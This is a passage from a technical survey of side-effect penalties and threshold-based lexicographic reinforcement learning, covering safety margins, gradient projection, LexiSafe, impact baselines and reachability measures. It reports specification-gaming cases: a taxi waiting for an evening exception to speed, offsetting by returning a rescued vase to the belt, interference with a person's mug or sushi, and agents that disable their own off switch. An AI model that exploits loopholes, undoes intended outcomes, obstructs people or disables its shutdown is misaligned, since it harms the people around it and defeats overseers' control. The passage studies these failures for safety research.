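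A designer can instead add a safety margin, so that an action passes only if its estimated value clears the threshold by that margin. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) train several networks to estimate the cost, then use the average estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For side-effect values, the designer would subtract the multiple instead. If three networks estimate −3, −4 and −5, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is about 0.8. Subtracting twice the standard deviation gives about −5.6, so the action misses a threshold of −5. The margin is larger where the networks' estimates differ more, which is usually where the agent has little experience.

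The bound also makes the agent reject actions that are in fact acceptable. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies a similar bound to learning from a fixed set of recorded data, and accepts a narrower set of feasible policies in return for safety.

Wu and colleagues try to recover some of the lost reward by adding a penalty that steadies the policy near the limit. The agent then gathers more experience there, the networks' estimates converge, and the margin shrinks.

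Gao and colleagues make the margin depend on past accidents. Their agent stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, then reduces the extra cost if its estimates become too pessimistic. This significantly reduced violations in their experiments while keeping task performance similar to that of other methods. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still list biased cost estimates among the causes of violations. They steady the estimates by learning a distribution of costs instead of only an average.

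Adding a margin to the threshold can hurt performance especially badly under TLO because an action that narrowly fails loses all its priority. If the trader's designer raised the threshold from 0.88 to 0.92 to exclude teleporting, the best policy would no longer qualify. The only qualifying policy would take the indirect route both ways, and the average time would rise from 14.5 to 22. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes the choice of threshold as somewhat arbitrary. When the designer is free to choose, a threshold midway between the values of two policies is safer than one that matches either value, but finding the midpoint requires knowing roughly what the values are.

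Another remedy is to replace the jump at the threshold with a slope. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that almost any multi-objective rule, including those based on thresholds, has a smooth version with a parameter that controls how sharp the change is. In the example with values (10, 5) and (8.5, 6), suppose the penalty grows by 1 point for every 0.01 below 8.8, up to 100. The second action's true utility is then 6 − 30 = −24, and choosing it by mistake loses 29 points instead of 99. If its first value were 8.79, both actions would have a utility of 5, and the mistake would lose nothing.

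But a slope lets the agent accept more harm in exchange for better task performance. An action worth (8.79, 7) would now score 6 and beat (10, 5), even if the agent knew that the action missed the threshold. The designer also has to choose how steep the slope should be, which brings back some of the difficulty of choosing a weight. SFELLA has a similar tradeoff between smoothness and a firm limit.

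Vamplew and colleagues also tested Chebyshev distance, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. When all estimates were too high by the same amount, it made fewer and less serious mistakes than TLO, but more than a weighted sum. Like a weighted sum, it doesn't enforce a fixed limit on side effects.

None of these changes fixes interference under ESR, because the agent still stores only an average. Vamplew and colleagues suggest storing the probability of each outcome, so that the agent can score (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1) separately and get the correct utility of 9, though it then has much more to learn. They also point to a method that applies the utility function to the running total after each step and rewards the agent for the change in utility. Ordinary single-reward learning can then maximise ESR directly, but the agent no longer has separate estimates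 that would show its owner how much damage to expect.

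## Learning methods that judge whole policies

When choosing among nine complete policies, Ding and colleagues' Space Traders agent found the best one almost every time. Larger environments have far too many policies to list, but an agent can start with one policy and improve it gradually, as policy-gradient methods do. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) set the probability of each action in each state. The agent estimates how a small change to each parameter would affect the policy's average return. These rates of change form the gradient, a vector that points in the direction of fastest improvement. The agent adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction and repeats the process.

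Each update step is meant to raise the average return measured from the start of the episode, which is what a limit on averages (SER) restricts. Tercan and Prabhu argue that this approach suits TLO better than Q-learning does, because the agent needs neither a Bellman equation nor a different threshold in each state.

Gradual change could also let the trader correct its policy. It had learned to fly out indirectly and return directly, for an average outcome of (0.9, −19.9), and switching either leg alone didn't help. Suppose it shifts the probabilities for both legs together. Halfway through, when it takes each route half the time on each leg, it averages (0.9025, −17.25). When the shift is complete, it reaches the best deterministic policy, at (0.9, −14.5). Every policy along the way meets the threshold of 0.88, and each is faster than the one before. The agent only needs a way to find steps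 that save time without lowering the success rate.

### Protecting the objectives already met

Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm computes a separate gradient for each objective and works on the highest-priority objective still below its threshold. If a robot's side-effect value is −8 and the threshold is −5, the algorithm follows only the side-effect gradient. Once the value reaches −5, the algorithm moves on to the task. The task gradient may point towards more damage, so the algorithm replaces it with the nearest direction that should leave the side-effect value intact.

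A very small step improves the side-effect value if it is less than 90 degrees from the side-effect gradient, and leaves the value unchanged at exactly 90 degrees. An earlier method by Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya allowed any direction up to 90 degrees. But a longer step in such a direction can lower the value, just as someone who sets off level along the side of a rounded hill and keeps walking straight ends up lower down. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the step to lie within a cone around the gradient, at most $90^\circ - \Delta$ from it, where $\Delta$ is a caution angle that the designer chooses.

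Let $g$ be the task gradient, $a$ the protected gradient and $\phi$ the angle between them. If $g$ lies outside the cone, the algorithm projects it onto the cone's edge:

$$g^p = \frac{\cos\Delta\,\sin(\Delta+\phi)}{\sin\phi}\left(g + a\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|a\|}\,(\sin\phi\tan\Delta - \cos\phi)\right)$$

Suppose the policy has two parameters, with $a = (1, 0)$ and $g = (-1, 1)$, so the angle between the gradients is 135 degrees. With no caution angle, the projection is (0, 1), which drops the harmful part of the step. With a caution angle of 10 degrees, it is about (0.14, 0.80). This step slightly improves the side-effect value, but it improves task performance about a third less than (0, 1) would.

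With more objectives, the algorithm projects onto each protected cone in turn and then checks that the result lies in all of them. If it doesn't, the algorithm stops.

Cautious steps tend to push a protected objective above its threshold, which wastes effort because TLO does not reward the excess. To limit this, the algorithm can stop protecting an objective while its value exceeds the threshold by more than a set buffer. With a threshold of −5 and a buffer of 1, the robot would protect the side-effect value only when it was −4 or lower.

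Tercan and Prabhu tried the option on two simple mathematical functions, with a threshold of −0.5 on the first. Without it, the first function ended at −0.450 and the second at −0.580. With a buffer of 0.01, they ended at −0.496 and −0.554, which left the first function just above its threshold. The algorithm also zigzagged, repeatedly lowering the first function too far and then correcting. Neither run found the best solution, since setting both parameters to 0.35 in the functions as published meets the threshold and gives −0.445 on the second function.

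### What the guarantee assumes

Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with small enough steps, objectives that have met their thresholds never get worse. The current objective improves at every step until it reaches its optimum or the cones leave no direction to move in. The proof assumes that each objective is a concave and smooth function of the parameters. A concave function is shaped like a single rounded hill, so an agent that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak. In a smooth function, the slope changes at a rate of at most some constant $L$.

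For two objectives, a step of size $\alpha$ (the multiple of the projected gradient that the agent moves) protects the first objective if

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\sin\Delta\,\|a\|}{L\,\sin(\Delta+\phi)\,\|g\|}$$

With a caution angle of 0, the limit is 0, so the guarantee doesn't cover any step larger than 0. The limit also shrinks with the protected gradient $a$, which gets smaller as an objective approaches its best attainable value. This is awkward for a low-impact agent whose threshold is the best attainable value, such as an agent with a threshold of 0 in Doors.

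The value of a neural-network policy is generally not a concave function of its parameters. Even Space Traders violates the concavity assumption if the parameters are the two route probabilities. The half-and-half policy has a time value of −17.25, while the two policies it mixes average −17.2, and a concave function would give the mixture at least that average.

The proof also uses exact gradients, whereas a learning agent has to estimate them. Tercan and Prabhu combined their algorithm with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that runs an episode and then makes each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. Their version checks the thresholds against the return of that single episode. In Space Traders, each mission scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, so the agent would work on speed after every success and on safety after every failure, whatever its true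 success rate. With the buffer option on and a buffer below 0.12, it would stop protecting the success rate after each success. A designer could match SER more closely by comparing the threshold with the average return over many episodes.

### Mazes and a fruit tree

The algorithm's first reinforcement-learning test was a maze with two objectives. The more important one takes off 4 or 5 points for each bad tile and adds 1 point at the goal, and the other takes off 1 point per step. The more important objective is a path objective with a threshold, the case in which TLQ fails without a running total. Seven of ten training runs with different random seeds produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 episodes. In a successful run that Tercan and Prabhu plotted, the agent got slower as it learned to avoid the bad tiles, then became faster.

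In the second maze, the first priority was reaching the goal and the second was avoiding bad tiles. A TLQ agent can stand still forever in such a maze. After 4,000 episodes, four of ten runs reached the same 90% standard.

The third test was a fruit tree, where five left-or-right choices lead to one of 32 fruits. Each fruit contains random amounts of six nutrients, and the agent must find the one that fits the user's preferences. TLQ failed, although it had worked on an earlier problem with the same types of objective, so Tercan and Prabhu suspect that it works poorly with many objectives. Projection without a caution angle also failed. The new algorithm found the right fruit with a suitable caution angle, but its performance was sensitive to that angle, and the results are averages over only three seeds.

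In these experiments, the method solved problems that TLQ could not, but not reliably. Three of ten runs failed in one small maze and six of ten in the other. With so few runs, the success rates are rough estimates, with 95% confidence intervals of about 35% to 93% for the first maze and 12% to 74% for the second. In a simulator, a designer could train several agents and keep one that passes a test. But even a successful agent may fail in one episode out of ten, since its policy is stochastic. Tercan and Prabhu kept the action probabilities close together so that the agent would continue to explore. They expect a more stable base method than REINFORCE to do better. None of the three environments has random transitions.

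### Strict priority with a small tolerance

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed one family of algorithms that uses Q-values and another that uses policy gradients. In both, the agent maximises the first reward and then, among the policies that do so, maximises the second, with no fixed threshold. In the cluttered room, an agent trained this way would choose Idle. Tercan and Prabhu describe the method as a strict ordering. This is more accurate than the summary of lexicographic learning in *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as satisfying the most important objective first, which could suggest a threshold. Skalse and colleagues see strict ordering as an advantage, because a designer who wants the safest possible agent doesn't need to know in advance how safe it can be.

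The value-based methods filter actions much as TLQ does, but keep every action whose estimated value is within a small tolerance of the best. Without this tolerance, random error in the estimates would nearly always make one of two equally safe actions look slightly better, and the agent would choose that action without considering the task.

Skalse and colleagues prove that these algorithms converge to an optimal policy, including when transitions are random. The proof requires finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards, and either discounting or certainty that every episode ends. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, with a learning rate that falls at a suitable speed. Finally, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in a state. (Read literally, this rules out exact ties, which are the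 reason for having a tolerance, so it presumably refers to differences other than zero.)

A designer usually can't know that smallest difference beforehand. But for any tolerance $\tau$, the agent's eventual loss on each of the first two objectives is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 10 points. The loss on a third objective has no such limit. The tolerance can admit an action slightly worse than the best on the first objective, and the agent may choose it because it does well on the second, however bad it is for the third.

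The policy-gradient family first improves the first objective, $K_1$, until it settles at some value $k_1$. It then maximises the second objective, $K_2$, subject to $K_1 \ge k_1 - \tau$. Each step follows

$$\nabla K_2 + \lambda \nabla K_1, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(k_1 - \tau - K_1)\big)$$

where $\nabla$ denotes a gradient and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the first objective is too low and falls when there is room to spare, so the designer doesn't have to tune it. In practice, both objectives learn at once, but the second learns so much more slowly that the first has effectively settled.

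These algorithms have the same convergence guarantees as the single-reward method they build on, such as A2C or PPO. With A2C, they are guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy helps. The guarantee for PPO is convergence to a global optimum, but with an error that disappears only as the neural networks become infinitely wide.

A designer could adapt this method to TLO by replacing $k_1$ with the lower of $k_1$ and the threshold, which gives the same limit as the two-step solution for TLO. Skalse and colleagues did not test this version.

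They tested their algorithms as a way of enforcing safety, comparing them with three methods for constrained problems in three simulated environments with ten runs each.

In a large grid with unsafe squares, a random push moved the agent on 10% of steps. The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. The two policy-gradient agents were about as safe as two of the competitors and earned the most reward. When the agents had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region, the value-based agent earned the most reward of those that learned fairly safe policies. The policy-gradient agents were safer but earned somewhat less reward.

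In the third environment, a car had to cross a busy intersection. Every algorithm caused about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but some learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent improves on the second objective when the first is too difficult. For a low-impact agent, this would be a serious failure, because the agent would get better at its task while doing as much damage as one acting at random.

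### Learning from recorded data

Skalse and colleagues' algorithms don't guarantee safety while they learn. LexiSafe avoids new accidents during training by learning only from recorded behaviour, some of which may be unsafe.

The method first estimates how much each recorded action's cost differed from the usual cost in that state. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with lower relative costs. With the standard setting, an action that costs 1 point less than usual gets about 2.7 times the normal weight, and one that costs 1 point more gets about 0.37 times. A second phase adjusts the same policy to favour actions that earn more reward, with a penalty on cost that rises when estimated cost exceeds a set limit. In both phases, the policy has to stay close to the recorded behaviour because the agent can't test actions that aren't in the data.

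This agent has a fixed limit, unlike Skalse and colleagues' agents, and pursues reward among all policies that stay within it. If at least one policy stays within the limit, the agent's goal is the same as TLO's with a threshold on average cost.

Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on 12 simulated tasks, using 250 test episodes per task. They divided each average cost by its limit, so a policy passes if the result is below 1. LexiSafe passed on all 12 tasks, as did two of its five competitors, FISOR and LSPC-O. The table compares the averages for the two groups of tasks.

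| Method | Reward, 5 Safety Gym tasks | Cost | Reward, 7 Bullet Safety Gym tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe earned slightly more reward than LSPC-O but incurred two to four times the cost. This fits the use of a threshold, under which differences in cost below the limit don't matter. An owner who would still prefer less damage might choose LSPC-O. The scores are averages, so a policy whose average cost is within the limit may still exceed it in some episodes.

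Another experiment ranked two harms, crashing and speeding, for a simulated car. When crashes ranked first, the agent reduced crashes, then speeding, and then improved its reward. With the order reversed, it reduced speeding before crashes. A weighted sum did not produce a satisfactory policy at any crash weight tried, up to 5,000 times the weight on speeding.

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the policy's average cost can exceed the allowed amount. The excess shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. The proof requires the recordings to cover every situation and action that the new policy will produce, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult to check. The proof also covers only the policy from the first phase, before the agent starts to pursue reward. Yang and colleagues assume, with support from the 12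 tasks but without proof, that the second phase preserves what the agent learned in the first.

The adjustable penalty has a similar weakness. The single-cost algorithm estimates cost from a sample of the recordings, so the estimate reflects the cost of the recorded behaviour. This matches the new policy's cost only if the new policy behaves similarly.

### A taxi that waits for an exception

Agents that follow social or legal norms can use the same priority order, with norm violations in place of side effects. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes training a simulated taxi in which software representatives of the taxi company and the police argue over whether a norm applies. The taxi loses a point on its violation objective if it breaks a norm that applies. It chooses each action from Q-values, unlike the methods that adjust whole policies.

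In one example, the taxi can stop in the road for a passenger, which is worth 100 points, or drive to a nearby parking space at 30, 50 or 70 kilometres per hour, for 40, 60 or 80 points. Stopping in the road and driving at 70 each break a norm, so the taxi drives at 50.

The thesis tested the agent on a 10-by-10 grid, with two million training steps. The agent scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking a norm. In a variant that didn't penalize time spent without a passenger, it achieved the maximum of 140.5, but the taxi had learned to wait until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed. The thesis calls this norm avoidance. A low-impact agent could do something similar if its impact measure didn't count damage at certain times or in certain places.

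Another version of the taxi tolerated one violation per choice. In a grid with a shortcut across a short stretch of pavement, it took the shortcut and earned more than the strict version. But the tolerance applies to each choice separately, so violations can add up, as they did for the robot passing the ten shelves.

### What each method guarantees

The table compares the methods' guarantees during and after training, and whether these cover random transitions.

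| Method | During training | After training | Random transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic Projection Algorithm | Objectives already met don't get worse, if values are concave and gradients exact | Optimum, or a point where no cautious step helps, under the same assumptions | Covered in theory if the agent knows the true averages, but the tested version checks single episodes |
| Skalse and colleagues, value-based | None | Strict optimum if the tolerance is small enough | Covered |
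| Skalse and colleagues, policy-gradient | None | Local or global optimum, depending on the base method | Covered |
| LexiSafe | No new accidents, because the agent only uses recordings | Limited excess cost after the first phase, if the recordings cover enough | Covered for average cost |
| Norm-following taxi | None | None proved | None proved |

The guarantees for the policy-gradient methods and LexiSafe concern averages, and these methods can learn stochastic policies. With a threshold of −5 on the average, they could learn the even mixture of Fast and Idle in the cluttered room, even though ten objects fall on some days. Judging whole policies solves the Space Traders problem, but it also allows this mixture.

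If the owner wants a limit on each day, the designer can give the side-effect reward once, at the end of the day, as the total or the threshold, whichever is lower. Fast then scores −10, and Careful and Idle both score −5. The mixture of Fast and Idle averages −7.5, so it ranks below Careful. Any policy that sometimes misses the threshold scores below −5 on average, so a strict ordering will select only policies that always meet it, if any exist. Skalse and colleagues' algorithms could therefore enforce a threshold on every episode without changing the ordering, as long as the state includes the running total.

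## Whether a threshold escapes the choice of baseline

A side-effect objective compares the robot's surroundings with a baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened, so measuring impact requires a default world to serve as the baseline. The choice of baseline didn't matter in the cluttered room, because nothing there moved unless the robot moved it. But if the owner takes a mug from the table while the robot is working, the room ends up with one object fewer than when the robot started, and the baseline determines whether the objective counts the missing mug as a side effect.

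A threshold replaces only the weight $\lambda$ in the weighted penalty, $R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b)$. The designer still has to choose the distance $d$ and the baseline $b$, even for an owner who allows five changed objects and may not mind exactly how the robot counts them.

### Three baselines and their faults

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Penalising distance from it would cause interference, where the agent resists every other source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. Amodei and colleagues called this penalty very naive for that reason.

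*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tests for interference in a small gridworld called Sushi. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can take a route that takes the dish off the belt or an equally long one that leaves the dish alone. Once the person has eaten the sushi, no action can restore it, so an agent that tries to preserve the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

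The inaction baseline is the state the surroundings would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. This baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In a second gridworld, Vase, a belt carries a vase towards an edge where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect its 50 points and then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. Lindner and colleagues trace it to the task reward, which usually covers completing the task but not the consequences that made it worth doing.

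The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so putting it back counts as a new change. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken whatever the agent did on the last step. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what will follow if the agent does nothing from now on. The rollout from the state after the drop ends with a broken vase and the one from the baseline state doesn't, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

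*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices* (Victoria Krakovna, 2020) shows that rollouts don't fully solve the problem. In its example, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but will then run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. From then on the collision is the default outcome, so running the light adds no further penalty. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because the car would not have hit anyone if it had never set off.

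Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty even for spilling coffee in the car.

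### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The designer also needs a way to measure distance from the baseline. One option is to count changed objects, but then someone has to decide what qualifies as an object. Two well-known measures are based instead on what the agent could still do, which is meant to avoid this decision.

Relative reachability measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, if the outcomes of actions are certain, it is a discount factor raised to the number of steps needed. The distance between the current state $s_t$ and the baseline $b$ is the average loss of reachability over all states $s$:

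$$d_{RR}(s_t; b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(b;s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big)$$

In a room where the only lasting changes are broken vases, and with no discount, breaking one vase rules out every state in which that vase is whole. Those are half of all states, so the distance is 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises it to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. A limit of five vases would need a threshold of about −0.97, and a limit of six would need about −0.98. TLO is appealing partly because people can state its limits in familiar units, and it loses much of that advantage with this measure.

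Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed, replaces the list of states with a set of $n$ auxiliary reward functions. If $V_i(s)$ is the highest return the agent could earn on reward function $i$ from state $s$, the distance is

$$d_{AU}(s_t; b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|V_i(b) - V_i(s_t)\big|$$

If a robot could have earned 10 points for arranging flowers and 6 for mopping, and breaking the vase reduces the flower score to 0, the distance is 5. Because of the absolute value, the measure counts gains as well as losses. A robot that picks up a master key also moves away from the baseline, because it can then do many more things.

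*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares the three baselines under both measures, using Q-learning agents with a weighted penalty and averaging over 20 runs. For each combination, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one.

| Baseline | Takes the sushi away | Puts the rescued vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes, in most versions |
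| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

The starting-state agents scored 0 in Sushi, on a scale where 0 is interference and 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty caused the kind of disruption it was supposed to prevent.

The choice of distance measure can partly make up for a poor baseline. With the inaction baseline, an agent penalized by undiscounted relative reachability didn't offset in Vase when the penalty counted only losses of reachability. Rescuing the vase put no state out of reach, because the agent could always put it back on the belt. But in a separate environment where the agent could disable its own off switch, agents penalized only for losses disabled it, while those also penalized for gains did not.

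A measure based on the future can also need a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible later tasks, but they note that this reward can also give it an incentive to interfere. For instance, an agent that takes the sushi off the belt keeps every future task involving sushi possible.

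### Where the potential-based reward fits

The reward in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* measures the change in distance from a fixed reference state. In Doors, Sokoban and the two bottle tasks, this reference matches the environment's state at the start of an episode, so the measure effectively uses the starting-state baseline.

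Nothing in those four environments changes unless the agent acts, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are identical. TLO's good results there don't show how it would behave around people. In a room with an owner, the potential would fall by 1 when she took the mug, and the robot would receive +1 for putting it back.

A designer could keep the potential-based form and replace the fixed reference with the inaction baseline. *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) proves that, for penalties based on changes in distance, the total depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel write it, the penalty for a step is

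$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - d(s_t, b_t)$$

where the baseline $b_t$ can change over time. The owner's mug then drops out, because it also moves in the baseline.

The robot could no longer calculate its running total from the current state alone, as it could in the original version, because, as Krakovna points out, the inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed. The robot would need a clock and a model of what the owner would have done without it. If her behaviour is partly random, each moment has more than one possible baseline state, and Krakovna suggests drawing one at random from a simulation of inaction.

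The stepwise baseline doesn't fit this form. In Doors, doing nothing leaves an open door open, so closing it would earn nothing at best, and would add a second penalty under a measure that counts every difference. A potential-based agent gets credit for closing doors, which gives it an incentive to offset that its designers wanted. Like Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna considers offsetting desirable when it reverses something the agent did only as a means to its task, such as opening a door, and undesirable when it reverses the result of the task.

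Naiff and Goel add that timing matters, since people may have made decisions based on a change the agent made long ago. If a robot moved a bookcase in January and the owner then bought a sofa to fit the space, moving the bookcase back in June could do harm.

### What a threshold can absorb

The best argument that a threshold helps with the baseline starts from Naiff and Goel's point about tolerance. If the agent only has to keep its impact below some limit, the designer mainly needs the measure to be accurate below that limit. Above it, the measure only has to be good enough to steer the agent back. Overestimates are also safer than underestimates, because they restrict the agent more than necessary instead of letting it do harm.

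Naiff and Goel apply this to the impact measure as a whole, but the same reasoning applies to the baseline. Suppose the threshold is −5, the baseline is the starting state, and the robot's best plan disturbs two objects, for a score of −2. If the owner moves two more, the score falls to −4, which still meets the threshold. TLO treats −2 and −4 as equally good, so the robot does not interfere with the owner. In general, a baseline error of up to two objects has no effect if the robot's plan could disturb at least two more objects and still meet the threshold.

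The weakness of this argument is that a TLO agent uses up its allowance for even a small gain on the task. The first thing the owner moves then takes the total to −6, so the robot has to either do less damage itself beforehand or stop her from moving things. The threshold therefore absorbs baseline errors only when the agent gains nothing on the task by using its whole allowance.

TLO's other advantage, that the designer needs no exchange rate between harm and task reward, doesn't depend on the baseline. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the penalty weight $\lambda$ in fixed steps may jump from a value that makes the agent do nothing to one that makes it unsafe. When impact is a whole number of objects, some threshold selects each deterministic policy on the Pareto front, so a designer who loosens the threshold one object at a time can't skip any of them. But Lindner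 and colleagues also note that $\lambda$ can be read as the multiplier of an implied constraint, so that the penalised problem has the same solution as one with a limit on $d(s_t, b)$. On that reading, the weight and the limit both restrict the distance from the same baseline.

### When someone else moves the mug

Published work on impact measures has compared baselines under a weighted penalty, but there seems to be no published experiment that varies the baseline under TLO. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* makes the closest published argument, which is about constraints in general. It objects that a strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop an agent from making an omelette, however large the reward. The example below, which isn't from the literature, uses only the definition of TLO to extend that objection to changes that other people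 make.

Impact is the number of objects that differ from the starting state. The robot has three plans for the day, during which the owner may take a mug from the table. Tidy delivers 10 boxes and disturbs nothing. Shortcut delivers 12 but breaks a vase. Guard delivers only 2, because the robot spends time standing by the table so that the owner can't reach the mug.

| Plan | Boxes | Side effects if the owner wants the mug | Side effects if she doesn't |
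|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 12 | −2 | −1 |
| Guard | 2 | 0 | 0 |

She would presumably want Tidy in both cases. With a threshold of 0, the robot chooses Tidy on days when she leaves the mug alone. When she wants it, only Guard meets the threshold, so the robot blocks her no matter how many boxes Tidy would deliver.

Lowering the threshold to −1 allows for the mug. When she wants it, Tidy and Guard both meet the threshold, and the robot chooses Tidy because it scores higher on boxes. When she doesn't, the threshold still permits a score of −1, so the robot chooses Shortcut and breaks a vase. No threshold works in both cases, because any threshold above −1 leads to Guard when she wants the mug, and any threshold at or below −1 leads to Shortcut when she doesn't.

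A weighted penalty selects Tidy in both cases for any $\lambda$ between 2 and 8. The robot breaks the vase if $\lambda$ is below 2 and guards the mug if it is above 8. A suitable weight doesn't always exist. If Shortcut delivered 19 boxes, the robot would need a $\lambda$ above 9 to reject it and below 8 to leave the owner alone, so no weight would work. But a weight does let a large task loss count against interference.

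The next table shows which plan TLO selects if the designer changes the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the mug's absence counts as normal on days when the owner wants the mug, so Tidy scores 0 and Guard scores −1.

| Baseline | Threshold | She wants the mug | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | Guard | Tidy |
| Starting state | −1 | Tidy | Shortcut |
| Inaction | 0 | Tidy | Tidy |
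| Inaction | −1 | Shortcut | Shortcut |

A designer who allows one broken object has asked for the result in the last row, even though it looks bad. With the inaction baseline, the threshold limits only what the robot causes, whereas with the starting state as the baseline, it limits the total of what the robot and everyone else cause.

A designer could keep the starting state as the baseline and lower the threshold by 1 whenever the owner was going to move something. The robot would then choose Tidy every day. But the designer would need to know which changes the robot wasn't responsible for. Krakovna describes filtering out those changes as the baseline's role, so adjusting the threshold this way amounts to using an inaction baseline.

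A limit on the average does somewhat better. If the owner wants the mug on half of all days and the threshold on the average is −0.5, Tidy meets it exactly. The robot has no reason to guard the mug on some days so that it can break vases on others, because each guarded day would lose 8 boxes and each broken vase would gain only 2. But the designer has to know how often the owner wants the mug. If she wants it on only 30% of days, the robot breaks a vase on one day in five, and if she wants it on 70%, the robot guards the mug on one day in five.

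### Faults that a looser threshold does not remove

In the mug example, interfering hurt task performance, so relaxing the threshold stopped the agent from doing it. In Sushi, interfering doesn't hurt task performance, because both routes have the same number of steps. With the starting-state baseline and a threshold low enough to let the person eat, the two routes tie on clipped side effects and on the task. Vamplew and colleagues' definition of TLO then breaks the tie by the unclipped side-effect value, which favours taking the sushi away. Under that definition, an agent that can interfere without hurting task performance will do so at any threshold. Tercan and Prabhu's definition has no final tie-break, so the agent could take either route.

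Under TLO, the inaction baseline can lead to offsetting that the task reward would otherwise prevent. Krakovna proposes to prevent offsetting through the task reward. If the agent earns a point for every step on which the vase is intact, the reward can outweigh the penalty for differing from the baseline. This works only if task reward can make up for side effects, which TLO doesn't allow below the threshold. Suppose the side-effect objective counts any difference from the inaction baseline at the end of the episode, with a threshold of 0. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every policy that ends with an intact vase misses the threshold. The agent would take the vase off the belt, collect its reward for as long as possible, and put the vase back in time for it to break.

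A threshold of −1 would permit the rescue, but the designer would then have to count the task's intended effects in advance. Another solution is to measure only losses, as the undiscounted version of relative reachability did in Vase.

With the stepwise baseline, the car in Krakovna's example fails in a different way at each threshold. If the threshold allows no predicted collisions, the car can't set off when coasting would make it hit someone, even if it plans to brake. If the threshold allows one, the car can set off, but the predicted collision uses up the allowance. Braking at the light then doesn't improve the side-effect objective and delays the car, so it hits the pedestrian. A weighted penalty has the same fault, because the problem comes from when the penalty is applied.

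In environments that almost any action changes, a weighted penalty tends to make the agent do nothing. A threshold strict enough to rule out real harm might also leave standing still as the only acceptable policy. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, instead of comparing two particular courses of events. A robot that crosses a room may change next month's weather, but it hardly changes the probability of a storm. In 2021, they knew of no working measure based on this idea.

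### Slack and the least impact attainable

Slack removes one kind of baseline error because it measures the permitted loss from $V_1^*$, the best attainable side-effect value. If a change happens whatever the robot does, it lowers every policy's value and $V_1^*$ by the same amount, so the set of acceptable policies stays the same. For example, dust settling on the shelves would not change which policies are acceptable for a robot with slack, even if the robot compared the room with the starting state.

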